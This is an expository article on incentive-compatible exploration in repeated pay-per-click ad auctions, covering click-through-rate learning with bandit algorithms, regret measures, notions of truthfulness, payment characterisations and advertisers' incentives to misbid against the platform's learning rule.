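# Incentive-Compatible Exploration in Repeated Ad Auctions

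## The auction, the learning problem and what counts as incentive compatible

Search engines and many other websites sell advertising space by auction, usually with a new auction for every page view, and charge an advertiser only when a user clicks on the ad. To pick the right ad, the platform that runs the auction has to know how often users click on each one, and it can find out only by showing the ads. A bid therefore affects both who gets the current slot and which ads the platform learns about, which in turn changes who wins later auctions and at what price. Researchers who work on incentive-compatible exploration ask how a platform can keep learning without giving any advertiser a reason to bid something other than the true value of a click. They draw on mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies rules under which participants do best by reporting honestly, and on the theory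 of multi-armed bandits, the branch of machine learning that studies how to choose among options whose rewards can be learned only by trying them.

Paying per click suits advertisers. Devanur and Kakade (2009) point out in *The Price of Truthfulness for Pay-Per-Click Auctions* that an advertiser then only has to judge what a visitor to its website is worth, which is probably easier than judging what an impression (one showing of its ad) is worth. The platform has to convert between the two, because it allocates impressions but earns only on clicks. To do this, it needs the click-through rate (CTR), the probability that a user who sees the ad clicks on it.

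### The pay-per-click second-price auction

Take a single advertising slot and several advertisers. Advertiser $i$ has a private value $v_i$ for a click and bids $b_i$ per click, and the platform holds an estimate $f_i$ of the ad's CTR. In the pay-per-click second-price auction, as Feng, Liaw and Zhou (2024), in *Improved Online Learning Algorithms for CTR Prediction in Ad Auctions*, define it, the platform gives each ad the score $f_i b_i$ and shows the ad with the highest score. If the user clicks, the winner $i^*$ pays the runner-up's score divided by the winner's own CTR estimate:

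$$p = \frac{\max_{j \neq i^*} f_j b_j}{f_{i^*}}.$$

Suppose A bids 4 dollars with an estimated CTR of 0.10, and B bids 6 dollars with an estimated CTR of 0.05. A's score is 0.40 and B's is 0.30, so A wins despite the lower bid. If the user clicks, A pays 0.30/0.10 = 3 dollars.

Three dollars is also the lowest bid at which A would still have won, and A's bid cannot change that threshold. If a click is worth 4 dollars to A, a bid of 5 or 10 would have bought the same impression at the same price, and a bid under 3 would have lost A an expected profit of 10 cents. If a click were worth only 2 dollars, A would have to bid above 3 to win and would then lose a dollar on every click. No bid does better than the honest one, whatever B bids. This holds even if the CTR estimates are wrong, as long as they do not depend on the bids in the current round.

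Wrong CTR estimates can change who wins the auction and what the winner pays. If the platform had estimated A's CTR at 0.06, A's score would have dropped to 0.24 and B would have won, even though B's ad is worth 10 cents less per impression. An estimate that is too high leaves A the winner but lowers the price, because the price is calculated by dividing by A's estimated CTR. An advertiser therefore benefits from a high CTR estimate, and one who will bid again next week has reason to care how the platform arrives at it.

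Real search pages have several slots, and platforms commonly sell them through a generalised version of this auction. Babaioff, Sharma and Slivkins (2008), in *Characterizing Truthful Multi-Armed Bandit Mechanisms*, justify their single-slot model by arguing that it makes the limits imposed by truthfulness easiest to see, and they expect the intuition to carry over to several slots. Most of the theory also uses a single-slot model.

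### Learning click-through rates

At the start neither side knows the CTRs. The survey *Learning in repeated auctions* (2020) describes the worth of an impression as the product of the value of a click, which the advertiser knows from the start, and the click itself, which is random. The platform sees the click only for the winner, after it has assigned the slot. When it shows A's ad, it learns something about A but nothing about B, because it never finds out whether the same user would have clicked on B's ad.

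This makes the platform's task a multi-armed bandit problem. The platform can exploit, showing the ad that looks best on current evidence, or explore, showing an ad partly to learn its CTR. Pure exploitation fails easily. An ad with a true CTR of 0.10 has a 35% chance of getting no clicks in its first ten impressions. If that happened, a platform that ranked ads by bid times raw click frequency would score the ad zero and never show it again, however high its bid, so it would never collect the data needed to correct the mistake.

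Bandit algorithms avoid the trap by ranking options on something more generous than the raw average. Upper confidence bounds (UCB) do it with an exploration bonus. In the version by Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, the index of an ad in round $t$ is

$$\tilde\rho_i = \hat\rho_i + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln t}{N_i}},$$

where $\hat\rho_i$ is the observed click frequency and $N_i$ the number of impressions so far. The bonus is roughly the margin of error. After 100,000 rounds it comes to 0.48 for an ad with 100 impressions and to 0.048 for an ad with 10,000. (Both are large next to a CTR of a few per cent, so exploration on this formula goes on for a long time.) An ad that the platform neglects sees its bonus creep up with $\ln t$ until the platform shows it again, and an ad that the platform has overrated loses its bonus as the impressions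 accumulate.

Posterior sampling, or Thompson sampling, relies on chance. The platform keeps a probability distribution over each CTR, draws one value from each distribution, and ranks the ads as if the draws were the truth. If every CTR between 0 and 1 looked equally likely at the start, and the ad has had $c_i$ clicks in $N_i$ impressions, the draw is

$$\theta_i \sim \mathrm{Beta}(1 + c_i,\; 1 + N_i - c_i).$$

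For the unlucky ad with no clicks in ten impressions, about 31% of the draws exceed 0.10, so it still gets shown sometimes. With more data, the distribution narrows and the draws settle near the true CTR.

Babaioff, Sharma and Slivkins describe how to turn either algorithm into an auction in one step, by treating the index or the draw as the CTR estimate and multiplying it by the bid. The estimate in any given round doesn't depend on that round's bids, but it depends heavily on earlier bids because they determined which ads the platform showed.

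### Welfare regret and revenue regret

Regret is how much worse the platform does than if it had known every CTR from the start. Auction theorists measure it in two ways, which sometimes give different results.

Welfare is the total value that advertisers get from clicks. Payments drop out, since whatever an advertiser pays the platform receives. With fixed values $v_i$, true CTRs $\rho_i$ and $T$ rounds, the best possible policy shows the ad with the largest $\rho_i v_i$ every time, and

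$$\text{welfare regret} = T \max_i \rho_i v_i - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \rho_{i_t} v_{i_t}\right],$$

where $i_t$ is the ad shown in round $t$. A platform might seem to have little reason to care about its advertisers' surplus, but Babaioff, Sharma and Slivkins observe that platforms compete with one another for advertisers.

For revenue the benchmark has to be lower. Even with every CTR known and only one round to play, the platform cannot collect $\max_i \rho_i v_i$, because it does not know the values. What it can collect is the revenue of a second-price auction, which is the second-largest of the numbers $\rho_i v_i$. Devanur and Kakade therefore measure loss against that amount:

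$$\text{revenue regret} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \operatorname{smax}_i\, \rho_i v_{i,t} - \mathbb{E}[\text{revenue}],$$

with smax for "second-largest" and a value that may change from round to round.

An example from Feng and colleagues shows how much welfare regret and revenue regret can differ. Two ads both have a true CTR of 0.5, and a click is worth 1 to one advertiser and 2 to the other. With correct estimates, the advertiser with value 2 wins and pays 1 per click, so the platform earns 0.5 per impression on average. If the platform overestimates the winner's CTR as 0.8, the same ad wins and welfare regret is zero, but the price falls to 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 per click and revenue to 0.3125 per impression. Overestimating the runner-up's CTR raises the price, so revenue regret, unlike welfare regret, can be negative.

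Without strategic bidders, an algorithm can learn with little regret. Auer and colleagues proved that the expected regret of their UCB rule grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds when the gaps between the options stay fixed. In the worst case, where an adversary can make the gaps as small as it likes, the best algorithms have regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ rounds, or about a thousand rounds' worth in a million. These rates are the standard for judging a truthful auction.

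### Degrees of incentive compatibility

An auction is incentive compatible, or truthful, if an advertiser can do no better than bid its true value. This definition doesn't specify what the advertiser is trying to maximise or what it may know. Papers in this field make different assumptions about both, often while using the same term.

A click sequence records, for every ad and every round, whether the user in that round would click if the platform showed that ad. With ten ads and a million rounds, the sequence has ten million entries, of which the platform sees one million. Given a click sequence $c$ and the bids $b$ of all advertisers, advertiser $i$ receives $C_i(b; c)$ clicks over the whole run, pays a total of $P_i(b; c)$ and has utility $v_i C_i - P_i$.

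From weakest to strongest, the main notions are these:

| Notion | Whom it keeps honest | Other names |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Per-round truthful | a short-sighted advertiser, who cares only about the current round | stage-IC, within-period DSIC |
| Bayesian incentive compatible | a patient advertiser who shares the platform's priors and expects rivals to be honest | BIC |
| Truthful on average over clicks | a patient, risk-neutral advertiser, whatever the CTRs and the rivals' bids | truthful in expectation, stochastically truthful |
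| Truthful for every click sequence | a patient advertiser who could foresee every click | ex-post truthful, always truthful |

Per-round truthfulness compares utilities within one round. If $u_{i,t}(v; b_i, b_{-i})$ is the utility in round $t$ of an advertiser with value $v$ who bids $b_i$ against rivals' bids $b_{-i}$, the condition is

$$u_{i,t}(v; v, b_{-i}) \ge u_{i,t}(v; b_i, b_{-i})$$

for every round and all bids. The second-price auction meets it with UCB indices or posterior draws as CTR estimates, by the argument given for A and B. It leaves the patient advertiser free to take a small loss now in exchange for better estimates, or weaker competition, in later rounds.

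The remaining notions all concern the whole run. The strictest says that for every click sequence $c$ and all rivals' bids,

$$v_i C_i(v_i, b_{-i}; c) - P_i(v_i, b_{-i}; c) \;\ge\; v_i C_i(b_i, b_{-i}; c) - P_i(b_i, b_{-i}; c).$$

An advertiser who saw the complete list of clicks at the end would find that no other bid would have done better. Babaioff, Sharma and Slivkins give several reasons for requiring this guarantee. It does not assume that advertisers are neutral about risk, it does not depend on their beliefs about CTRs, and it holds even if the CTRs drift during the run.

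Averaging both sides of the inequality over random clicks, with the CTRs held fixed, gives truthfulness on average over clicks. Averaging again, over a prior for the CTRs and over the values of honest rivals, gives Bayesian incentive compatibility. An inequality that holds in every case also holds on average, so each condition implies the next, weaker one, but the converse is false. For example, overbidding in some auction might cost an advertiser 1 dollar on nine click sequences out of ten and earn 5 dollars on the tenth. Overbidding then loses 40 cents on average, so an advertiser who cannot predict clicks bids truthfully, but one who knew that the tenth sequence was coming would overbid.

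*Optimal Auction Design* (Myerson, 1981) used the Bayesian notion for a single sale. The seller and the bidders assign the same probabilities to one another's values, and honest bidding is an equilibrium, meaning that it is each bidder's best response when the others bid honestly. An auction can satisfy this notion or per-round truthfulness without satisfying the other, because per-round truthfulness covers only the current round but holds there whatever rivals bid. The Bayesian notion ranks higher here because it accounts for patient advertisers, which per-round truthfulness does not. It is the weakest of the whole-run notions, and it fails if an advertiser's beliefs differ from the platform's or if the advertiser expects rivals to bid dishonestly.

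The outcome of a randomised auction can depend on the platform's own coin tosses as well as on clicks. Babaioff, Kleinberg and Slivkins (2010), in *Truthful Mechanisms with Implicit Payment Computation*, treat the two differently because the platform controls its coins and can state the odds exactly, whereas any assumption about how users click may be wrong. They call an auction truthful for every click sequence if, on each sequence, honest bidding is best in expectation over the platform's coin tosses. The auction is universally truthful if honest bidding is also best for every outcome of those tosses.

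Some papers accept approximate truthfulness. The mechanism in *Dynamic Cost-Per-Action Mechanisms and Applications to Online Advertising* (Nazerzadeh, Saberi and Vohra, 2007), designed for a related market, is Bayesian incentive compatible only asymptotically. Babaioff, Sharma and Slivkins object that advertisers may lie even for a small gain, that doing so may mean bidding far from their true value, and that an advertiser who suspects rivals of lying may have still more reason to lie. They concede that approximate truthfulness is enough when advertisers will not bother to lie for small sums. That seems likely for many small advertisers but not for a large one with bidding software.

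Truthful bidding is of no use if honest advertisers stay away, so an auction should also be individually rational, meaning that an advertiser who bids honestly never ends up worse off than by not taking part. The second-price auction meets this condition on every click, because the winner's score is at least the runner-up's, which keeps the price from exceeding the bid. In a randomised auction, an honest advertiser may break even on average and still lose heavily on an unlucky draw, so Babaioff, Kleinberg and Slivkins want the condition to hold for every click sequence and every outcome of the auction's random choices.

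### Which allocation rules a payment can make truthful

A platform that wants to use a particular learning rule can ask whether some schedule of payments would make honest bidding optimal under it. For a single private number per bidder, here the value of a click, there is a complete answer. Myerson found it for the sale of one object. Two decades later Archer and Tardos, in *Truthful Mechanisms for One-Parameter Agents*, extended it to any setting in which a participant's benefit or cost is proportional to the amount allocated. (They state it for costs, and remark that the mirror image holds for values.)

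Fix the rivals' bids and let $x(b)$ be the number of clicks an advertiser receives by bidding $b$. The allocation is monotone if raising the bid never lowers $x$. A payment that makes honesty optimal exists if and only if the allocation is monotone, and, if an advertiser who bids zero is to pay zero, it must be

$$P(b) = b \cdot x(b) - \int_0^b x(z)\, dz.$$

The need for monotonicity follows from two inequalities. For values $v < v'$, truthful bidding at $v$ requires $v\,x(v) - P(v) \ge v\,x(v') - P(v')$, and truthful bidding at $v'$ requires $v'x(v') - P(v') \ge v'x(v) - P(v)$. Adding these inequalities cancels the payments and leaves $(v' - v)(x(v') - x(v)) \ge 0$, so the higher value must receive at least as many clicks.

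To see where the formula comes from, suppose an advertiser's bid rises slowly from zero and one extra click arrives when it reaches $z$. That click must cost exactly $z$. If it cost less, an advertiser with a value just under $z$ would overbid to get it, and if it cost more, an advertiser with a value just over $z$ would underbid to avoid it. So the advertiser pays, for each click, the lowest bid that would have won it. Say an advertiser gets no clicks over a whole run with a bid below 1 dollar, 20 clicks with a bid between 1 and 2 dollars, and 50 with any higher bid. At a bid of 4 dollars, the advertiser owes 20 × 1 + 30 × 2 = 80 dollars. The formula gives the same total, 4 × 50 − (20 × 1 + 50 × 2) = 80. The second-price auction has a single threshold, which for A was the 3 dollars A paid.

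Research in this field relies on the claim that no other payment makes the mechanism incentive compatible. *Characterization of incentive compatible single-parameter mechanisms revisited* (Apt and Heering, 2022) argues that earlier work had not properly established this claim, and gives an elementary proof.

The theorem applies to each of the whole-run notions, depending on how one reads $x$. If $x$ is the number of clicks on one particular click sequence, and the condition holds for every such sequence, the auction is truthful for every click sequence. If $x$ is an expected number of clicks, the auction is truthful on average, and if the expectation also covers rivals' values, it is Bayesian incentive compatible. A designer can therefore start by checking whether the learning rule is monotone in the chosen sense. Computing the payment is harder. To charge the 80 dollars, the platform has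 to know that a bid of 1.50 would have brought 20 clicks, even though nobody bid 1.50 in that run and the platform might have shown different ads if someone had.

### Where the question came from

Economists studied the general problem first, through dynamic auctions in which bidders receive private information over time and the priors are known to everyone. Aleksandrs Slivkins's textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) describes this work as probably the first appearance of bandits with incentives, based on working-paper dates. Computer scientists formulated the pay-per-click version in 2007, with values fixed from the start and no priors on CTRs.

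In *An Incentive-Compatible Multi-Armed Bandit Mechanism*, Gonen and Pavlov (2007) proposed an auction for search advertising that was meant to learn CTRs while keeping bidders honest. They reported that Google and Yahoo gave each new advertiser enough impressions to estimate its CTR within some margin of error. They knew of no analysis that bounded the welfare lost through this practice, and they noticed that the practice rewarded advertisers for repeatedly signing up as new ones.

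In the single-slot version of their mechanism, every advertiser submits one bid for the entire run. The platform starts with all advertisers in a pool and shows each ad in the pool once per pass. After each pass, it compares the scores and drops any advertiser whose score trails the best by more than twice the current margin of error, which shrinks as the passes accumulate. Once only one advertiser is left, it gets all the remaining rounds. Throughout, an advertiser who receives a click pays the second-highest score divided by its own CTR estimate.

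Gonen and Pavlov claimed that the mechanism was truthful with high probability, except when the platform misjudged the CTRs. They argued that honesty is best in every round and therefore best overall, since no advertiser can gain by giving up utility in some periods to win it back in others. This last step fails for a patient advertiser, because the proof accounts for how a bid affects the advertiser's own survival in the pool but not how it affects its rivals' survival. Suppose A has the highest score and bids honestly, while B, whose score is close behind, stays in the pool for many passes and takes half the impressions. If A bids more, the gap between their scores widens, the platform drops B sooner, and A gets the impressions that would have gone to B. The price A pays for them is below its value and does not depend on its bid.

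Devanur and Kakade pointed out in their review of related work that the auction is not truthful even for a single slot, contrary to its authors' claims. By the payment theorem, only one price schedule could make this allocation truthful, and that schedule depends on clicks that the platform never observed. In the example with A and B, the platform can work out what A owes only if it knows how many clicks A would have received at each lower bid, and so how long B would have stayed in the pool. That depends on whether users would have clicked on B's ad in passes after the platform had stopped showing it.

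Gonen and Pavlov (2009) repeated the claim of truthfulness with high probability in *Adaptive incentive-compatible sponsored search auction*. Devanur and Kakade had used the missing clicks to help prove a general lower bound on the revenue regret of truthful auctions, and that bound also covers auctions that fail to be truthful with some small probability.

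## How a patient advertiser gains by bidding against the learning rule

A patient advertiser can gain by misstating its value even when the auction is truthful in each round. Earlier work on manipulating CTR estimates dealt with click fraud, as Babaioff and colleagues note, but an advertiser can influence the estimates through its bids alone. Li, Mahdian and McAfee, in *Value of Learning in Sponsored Search Auctions*, work out the best bid for an advertiser facing a platform that never explores.

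### One advertiser against a random price

The three authors, then at Yahoo, model a single slot from one advertiser's side. In each round the best rival score is a random value $p$, drawn independently from the same distribution. The advertiser values a click at $v$. Neither the advertiser nor the platform knows the ad's CTR, but both start from the same prior and see the same clicks, so after $k$ clicks in $N$ impressions they share the same estimate $\hat\lambda$, the posterior mean. The platform ranks ads by bid times $\hat\lambda$, with no bonus and no random draw. The advertiser wins if its bid $b$ satisfies $\hat\lambda b > p$, and then pays $p/\hat\lambda$ if the user clicks. The rounds go on forever, and a dollar in the next round is worth $\delta < 1$ dollars today.

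Both sides expect a click with probability $\hat\lambda$, so a charge of $p/\hat\lambda$ per click comes to $p$ per impression on average. Winning therefore brings an expected profit of $v\hat\lambda - p$ straight away. It also brings information. Let $U(k,N)$ be the advertiser's expected discounted profit from here on if it bids as well as it can. A win leads to $(k+1, N+1)$ or $(k, N+1)$, depending on whether the user clicks, and a loss leaves the record at $(k,N)$. The value of learning is the difference this makes on average:

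$$\Delta(k,N) = \hat\lambda\, U(k+1,N+1) + (1-\hat\lambda)\, U(k,N+1) - U(k,N).$$

Compared with losing, winning at price $p$ is worth $v\hat\lambda - p$ now plus $\delta\Delta$ later. The advertiser should therefore win exactly when $p < v\hat\lambda + \delta\Delta$, and since its score is $\hat\lambda b$, the bid that achieves this is

$$b^* = v + \frac{\delta}{\hat\lambda}\,\Delta(k,N).$$

Li and colleagues reach the same formula by writing out the full recursion for $U$ and setting its derivative to zero. Dividing by $\hat\lambda$ converts the value of learning from a per-impression to a per-click amount. If the CTR estimate is 2% and the information from one more impression is worth a tenth of a cent, a very patient advertiser bids 5 cents above its value per click. If everyone already knows the CTR, $\Delta$ is zero and bidding its true value is optimal for the advertiser.

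### Why one more impression cannot hurt

Extra information doesn't harm someone who decides alone, because they can ignore it. In an ad auction, the platform also gets the information and uses it to rank and price the ad. An impression without a click lowers the ad's estimated click-through rate, which makes the advertiser lose some later auctions and pay more per click in those it wins. Li and colleagues point out that it isn't clear in advance whether the platform's better knowledge helps or hurts the advertiser.

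Their Theorem 1 settles this with a copying argument. Consider two versions of the same advertiser with the same record of clicks. The first goes straight into the sequence of auctions, while the second and the platform first see the outcome of one extra impression. Suppose the second version copies the first by bidding $b\hat\lambda/\hat\lambda'$ wherever the first bids $b$ at estimate $\hat\lambda$, where $\hat\lambda'$ is the second version's updated estimate. Both then have the same score, win at the same prices and pay the same average amount per impression. The possible updated estimates average out to $\hat\lambda$, so the impressions are also worth the same on average. Copying thus earns the same profit as the first version, and the second version's best strategy can't earn less. So $\Delta \ge 0$, and the optimal bid is never below $v$.

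The argument works because the advertiser can adjust its bid to offset any change in the platform's estimate. If the estimated click-through rate falls from 0.10 to 0.08, a bid 25% higher restores the old score. The price per click also rises by 25%, but both sides now expect a fifth fewer clicks, so the expected cost per impression is unchanged.

To show that the advertiser sometimes strictly gains, Li and colleagues take a CTR prior and a price that are both uniform on $[0,1]$ (Theorem 2). The estimate is then $(k+1)/(N+2)$. This time the second version keeps its bid per click unchanged, so that its score moves with the estimate and it wins more often when its ad looks good. Its expected profit in a round is $\hat\lambda^2 b(v - b/2)$. Because the estimate enters squared, spreading it out around the same mean raises the average profit, and in the first auction the gain is

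$$b\left(v - \frac{b}{2}\right)\frac{(k+1)(N-k+1)}{(N+2)^2(N+3)^2}.$$

The fraction is the variance of the next estimate. If the ad's click frequency settles strictly between 0 and 1, the fraction falls like $1/N^2$. This is a lower bound, so the value of learning shrinks no faster than that.

Hummel and McAfee (2016), in *Machine Learning in an Auction Environment*, show that $1/N^2$ is also the actual rate for large $N$ when the price distribution is smooth. They study how a platform that wants to maximise welfare should bid on behalf of a new ad. The advertiser faces the same problem because the winner of a second-price auction pays what the impression was worth to the runner-up, so the advertiser's profit equals the welfare it adds. They explain that the estimate is typically off by about $1/\sqrt N$. The chance of showing the wrong ad and the loss from doing so are both of that order,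 so the expected loss per round is about $1/N$. One more impression reduces this loss by the difference between $1/N$ and $1/(N+1)$, or roughly $1/N^2$.

### A two-round example

A two-round example, which is not in Li and colleagues' paper, is enough to show the effect. Let $v = 1$ and $\delta = 1$, with the CTR prior and the price again uniform on $[0,1]$.

In the last round there is nothing left to learn for, so the advertiser bids honestly. With an estimate of $m$ it wins whenever $p < m$, and its expected profit is

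$$\int_0^m (m-p)\,dp = \frac{m^2}{2}.$$

If it lost the first round, the estimate is still 1/2 and the last round is worth 1/8. If it won, the estimate is now 2/3 (after a click) or 1/3 (after none), each with probability 1/2, and the last round is worth

$$\frac12\cdot\frac{(2/3)^2}{2} + \frac12\cdot\frac{(1/3)^2}{2} = \frac{5}{36}.$$

So $\Delta = 5/36 - 1/8 = 1/72$, and the best first bid is $1 + (1/72)/(1/2) = 37/36$, about 2.8% above value. Although the auction is truthful in each round, it is not even Bayesian incentive compatible, because this advertiser shares the platform's prior and assumes its rivals bid truthfully, yet still does better by overbidding.

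Overbidding raises the advertiser's expected profit over the two rounds by only about 0.04%, because it changes the outcome only if the price falls between 36/72 and 37/72, and is then worth just 1/144 on average. Hummel and McAfee find that, in general, the chance that the higher bid changes the winner and the gain when it does both shrink like $1/N^2$, so the expected gain is of order $1/N^4$.

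With a longer horizon, each impression is worth more to the advertiser, who can use what it reveals in more later auctions. Hummel and McAfee simulated 10,000 rounds with a discount factor of 0.9995 and a new ad whose CTR was about 1%, give or take 0.3 percentage points. In one setting, the optimal first-round bid was 4.2% above the honest one. An advertiser might not bother to compute the best bid for so little gain, but bidding software could do it with no extra effort.

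### Four motives for misbidding

Wanting one's own ad explored is only one reason to bid something other than the value of a click.

| Motive | Bid | Who has it | In Li and colleagues' model? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Get one's own ad explored | above value | an advertiser with an uncertain CTR, or one that knows the platform underrates its ad | yes, where both sides are equally uncertain |
| Delay one's own test | below value | an advertiser that knows the platform overrates its ad | no |
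| Let a rival win, so that the platform revises the rival's estimate | below value | an advertiser with an overrated or untested rival | no |
| Keep a rival untested | above value | a strong advertiser with an untested rival | no |

*Learning in Online Advertising* (Choi and Sayedi, 2018) illustrates all of these interests with an example. Advertiser A is established, bids 1 dollar and has a known CTR of 15%. B is new and also bids 1 dollar, and the platform estimates its CTR at 10% on average. A wins and pays 67 cents per click. If B's true CTR is 20%, B would like the platform to find out, because it would then win and pay 75 cents per click. To get tested, though, B has to raise its bid to 1.50 dollars to beat A, and pay that much for clicks worth 1 dollar. If B's true CTR is 5%, a test can only hurt it. A could gain or lose from a test of B. Its price would fall to 33 cents if B's CTR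 turned out to be 5%, but it would lose the slot if B's CTR turned out to be 20%.

In Li and colleagues' model B doesn't know which case it is in, and A doesn't react.

### When the advertiser knows more than the platform

One step in the proof of Theorem 1 relies on the advertiser and the platform sharing the same beliefs. The advertiser expects a charge of $p/\hat\lambda$ per click to cost $p$ per impression only if it also believes that the click rate is $\hat\lambda$. An advertiser that knows its ad is worse than the platform thinks expects to pay less than $p$ per impression, but each impression could end this discount by leading the platform to lower its estimate.

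In the two-round example, suppose the advertiser knows its CTR to be $\rho$ while the platform still starts from the uniform prior. With an estimate of $m$, the last round is then worth $\rho m/2$ to the advertiser, so it simply wants $m$ to be high. From its point of view, winning the first round moves the platform's estimate from 1/2 to $(1+\rho)/3$ on average, and the best first bid becomes

$$b^* = 1 + \frac12\left(\frac{1+\rho}{3} - \frac12\right).$$

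At $\rho = 0.8$ this is 1.05, and at $\rho = 0.2$ it is 0.95, so an overrated advertiser bids below its value to delay the platform's correction of its estimate. At $\rho = 0.5$, where the platform's estimate is correct, truthful bidding is optimal. Theorem 1's conclusion that nobody bids below value fails when advertisers have private information.

Prices must also vary for an advertiser to gain by underbidding to delay a test. *Hybrid Keyword Search Auctions* (Goel and Munagala, 2008) considers an overrated advertiser who plans only for the stretch of rounds in which it keeps winning against a constant rival score. If the platform's estimate falls steadily towards the truth, the advertiser can do no better than bid its value, because waiting would not get it a cheaper round in which to use its inflated estimate.

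An underrated advertiser faces a different problem. It deserves the slot but would lose it on the platform's estimate of its CTR, and correcting that estimate costs it money. Suppose its true CTR is 4%, the estimate is 2%, a click is worth 1 dollar to it, and a rival's score is 0.035. The advertiser then has to pay 1.75 dollars per click until enough clicks come in to raise the estimate. Goel and Munagala show that the total loss grows with the weight of the platform's pessimistic prior and can be arbitrarily large. They propose a hybrid auction, which accepts a bid per impression alongside the bid per click and ranks the ad on whichever gives the higher score. The underrated advertiser bids slightly less per impression than it knows an impression to be worth, and switches to bidding per click once the estimate has caught up, by which time its clicks have covered what it paid.

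Advertisers differ in how much they privately know about their CTR. Choi and Sayedi assume that a newcomer knows no more about its CTR than the platform does, which seems right for a new business with a new ad. Goel and Munagala have in mind advertisers that have a good idea of their CTR because they have run the same ad on other sites.

### When the price stays put, or rivals react

Li and colleagues' random price weakens the advertiser's incentive to overbid, because even a platform that never deliberately explores will show a poorly rated ad when the competition happens to be weak. Hummel and McAfee call this free exploration. If the price in the two-round example is instead fixed at 0.55, an honest advertiser with an estimate of 1/2 loses both rounds, never gets tested and earns nothing. If it overbids and wins, it loses 0.05 on average in the first round, but half the time its estimate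 rises to 2/3 and it earns about 0.117 in the second, for an average net gain of about 0.008. Winning is profitable at any constant price up to 5/9, so the advertiser is willing to bid up to 10/9, which is 11% above value, compared with 2.8% under the random price.

The model also assumes that the price distribution doesn't depend on who won before. If rivals' CTRs are uncertain too, this can't be right, because losing an auction means that the platform learns about the winner. Rashid, Rafieian and Ghili (2025), in *Auctions Meet Bandits*, extend the bid formula to this case:

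$$b^* = v + \frac{\delta}{\mu}\left[V_{\text{win}} - V_{\text{lose}}\right],$$

where $\mu$ is the probability of the event the advertiser pays for and the bracket compares its future profits after a win and after a loss. The bracket can be negative, and then the best bid is below value. In data from an app store that gives new ads generous initial estimates, they found that when the main advertiser on a search term lost to a newcomer, the price it could expect in the next auction typically fell by 2.7%. After a loss to an established rival it fell by only 0.4%. So there is something to be gained by losing on purpose, although few advertisers in that market seem to bid with this in mind.

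Choi and Sayedi let both sides act strategically. Their main model has two stages and two advertisers, an incumbent with a known CTR and a newcomer with an unknown one. Both advertisers value a click at 1. If the newcomer wins the first stage, the platform learns its CTR exactly. Otherwise, the platform keeps using the average. Both advertisers bid honestly in the second stage, so each one's first-stage bid equals its value plus or minus what testing the newcomer is worth to that advertiser.

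The newcomer always overbids, for much the same reason as in Li and colleagues' model. A good result brings it large profits later, while after a bad one it stops winning. The incumbent's best bid depends on its strength. Choi and Sayedi illustrate this with a newcomer's CTR uniform on $[0,1]$, a reserve price (the minimum score needed to win) of 0.25, and a second stage that counts half as much as the first. With these numbers, if the incumbent's CTR is 0.5, their formulas give bids of 1.125 for the newcomer and about 0.91 for the incumbent. This incumbent does better to let the newcomer win and hope for a bad result. An incumbent with a CTR above 0.75 overbids to keep the newcomer untested, but never by more than 1.6%.

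This blocking motive depends entirely on the reserve price. If the newcomer turns out to be weak, the incumbent's price can fall only as far as the reserve, which limits what the incumbent gains from a test. In Choi and Sayedi's formula, the incumbent never overbids when the reserve is zero. The motive can arise differently in other auctions, such as Gonen and Pavlov's mechanism, where an advertiser could profit by pushing a rival out of the pool early.

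When rivals can react, therefore, the newcomer still overbids, and others now underbid. Goel and Munagala consider this underbidding unlikely when there are many bidders, presumably because an advertiser who waits for one rival's estimate to drop may find another rival in its place.

### Too little exploration as a cause of dishonest bidding

Exploration is usually justified as a way for the platform to find its best ads. Li and colleagues also connect it to truthful bidding, because in their model the second-price auction stops being truthful when the platform doesn't explore. When the platform ranks an untested ad, it values an impression only for the clicks expected from it. The advertiser knows that the information from the impression is also valuable, so it raises its bid to make up the difference.

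Goel and Munagala show how closely the two can substitute for each other. They assume shared beliefs and advertisers who plan only for as long as they keep winning. If the platform never explores and the advertisers are patient, the advertisers overbid by just enough to produce the allocation that maximises welfare. If the advertisers are short-sighted and honest, the platform can get the same allocation by ranking ads on the Gittins index instead of the plain estimate. This index is the highest charge per impression at which it would still be worth showing the ad, for someone who earns 1 per click and may stop at any time. (In the two-round example with a constant price, the corresponding number is 5/9.)

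Li and colleagues conclude that a platform that allocated by such indices would remove the incentive to overbid. Gittins indices are hard to compute, so they propose a simpler exploration bonus instead. But ranking by the right index isn't enough if the platform keeps the usual payment rule. In the constant-price example, suppose the platform uses 5/9 instead of 1/2 as the ad's first-round estimate, both to rank the ad and to set its price per click. An honest advertiser now wins at prices up to 5/9, as it should. However, dividing by the larger number also makes each click cheaper, so the advertiser wants to win at prices up to about 0.595 and bids 7% above its value to do so. The overbidding is down from 11%, but it persists because the advertiser still doesn't pay the full price of the impression it learns from.

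## Keeping exploration apart from the auction

An advertiser gains by overbidding for information, or by underbidding to delay a test, only if its bid can change what the platform learns. The most direct remedy is for the platform to learn the CTRs first, in rounds where bids have no effect, and then sell the remaining rounds without learning anything more. Devanur and Kakade analysed such an auction, and Babaioff and colleagues independently arrived at almost the same one. Both groups also proved that no deterministic auction can do much better if it has to be truthful for every click sequence.

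### Free exploration and frozen estimates

Suppose $k$ advertisers compete for one slot over $T$ rounds. In Devanur and Kakade's auction the platform spends the first $\tau$ rounds showing the ads in turn, in an order it fixes beforehand, and charges nothing. It then computes one estimate per ad,

$$\hat\rho_i^+ = \hat\rho_i + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{2k}{\tau}\ln(kT)},$$

where $\hat\rho_i$ is the ad's click frequency in the free rounds. The margin $\varepsilon$ is large enough that, with probability at least $1 - 1/T$, every true CTR lies below its estimate. In each of the other $T - \tau$ rounds the platform runs the pay-per-click second-price auction with these estimates. Advertisers may submit a new bid every round, and their values may change. However many clicks come in during this phase, the platform never updates the estimates.

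The version by Babaioff and colleagues is even simpler. Each advertiser bids once, the platform ranks the ads by bid times the number of clicks each ad got in the free rounds, and the top ad gets all the remaining rounds at the second price.

The proof of truthfulness begins with the free rounds. No bid affects them, so no bid affects the estimates. Each paid round is then a second-price auction with fixed weights, in which an honest bid is best. An advertiser who does as well as possible in every round also does as well as possible over the whole run. That last step failed for Gonen and Pavlov's auction, but it holds here because a bid has no effect on later rounds.

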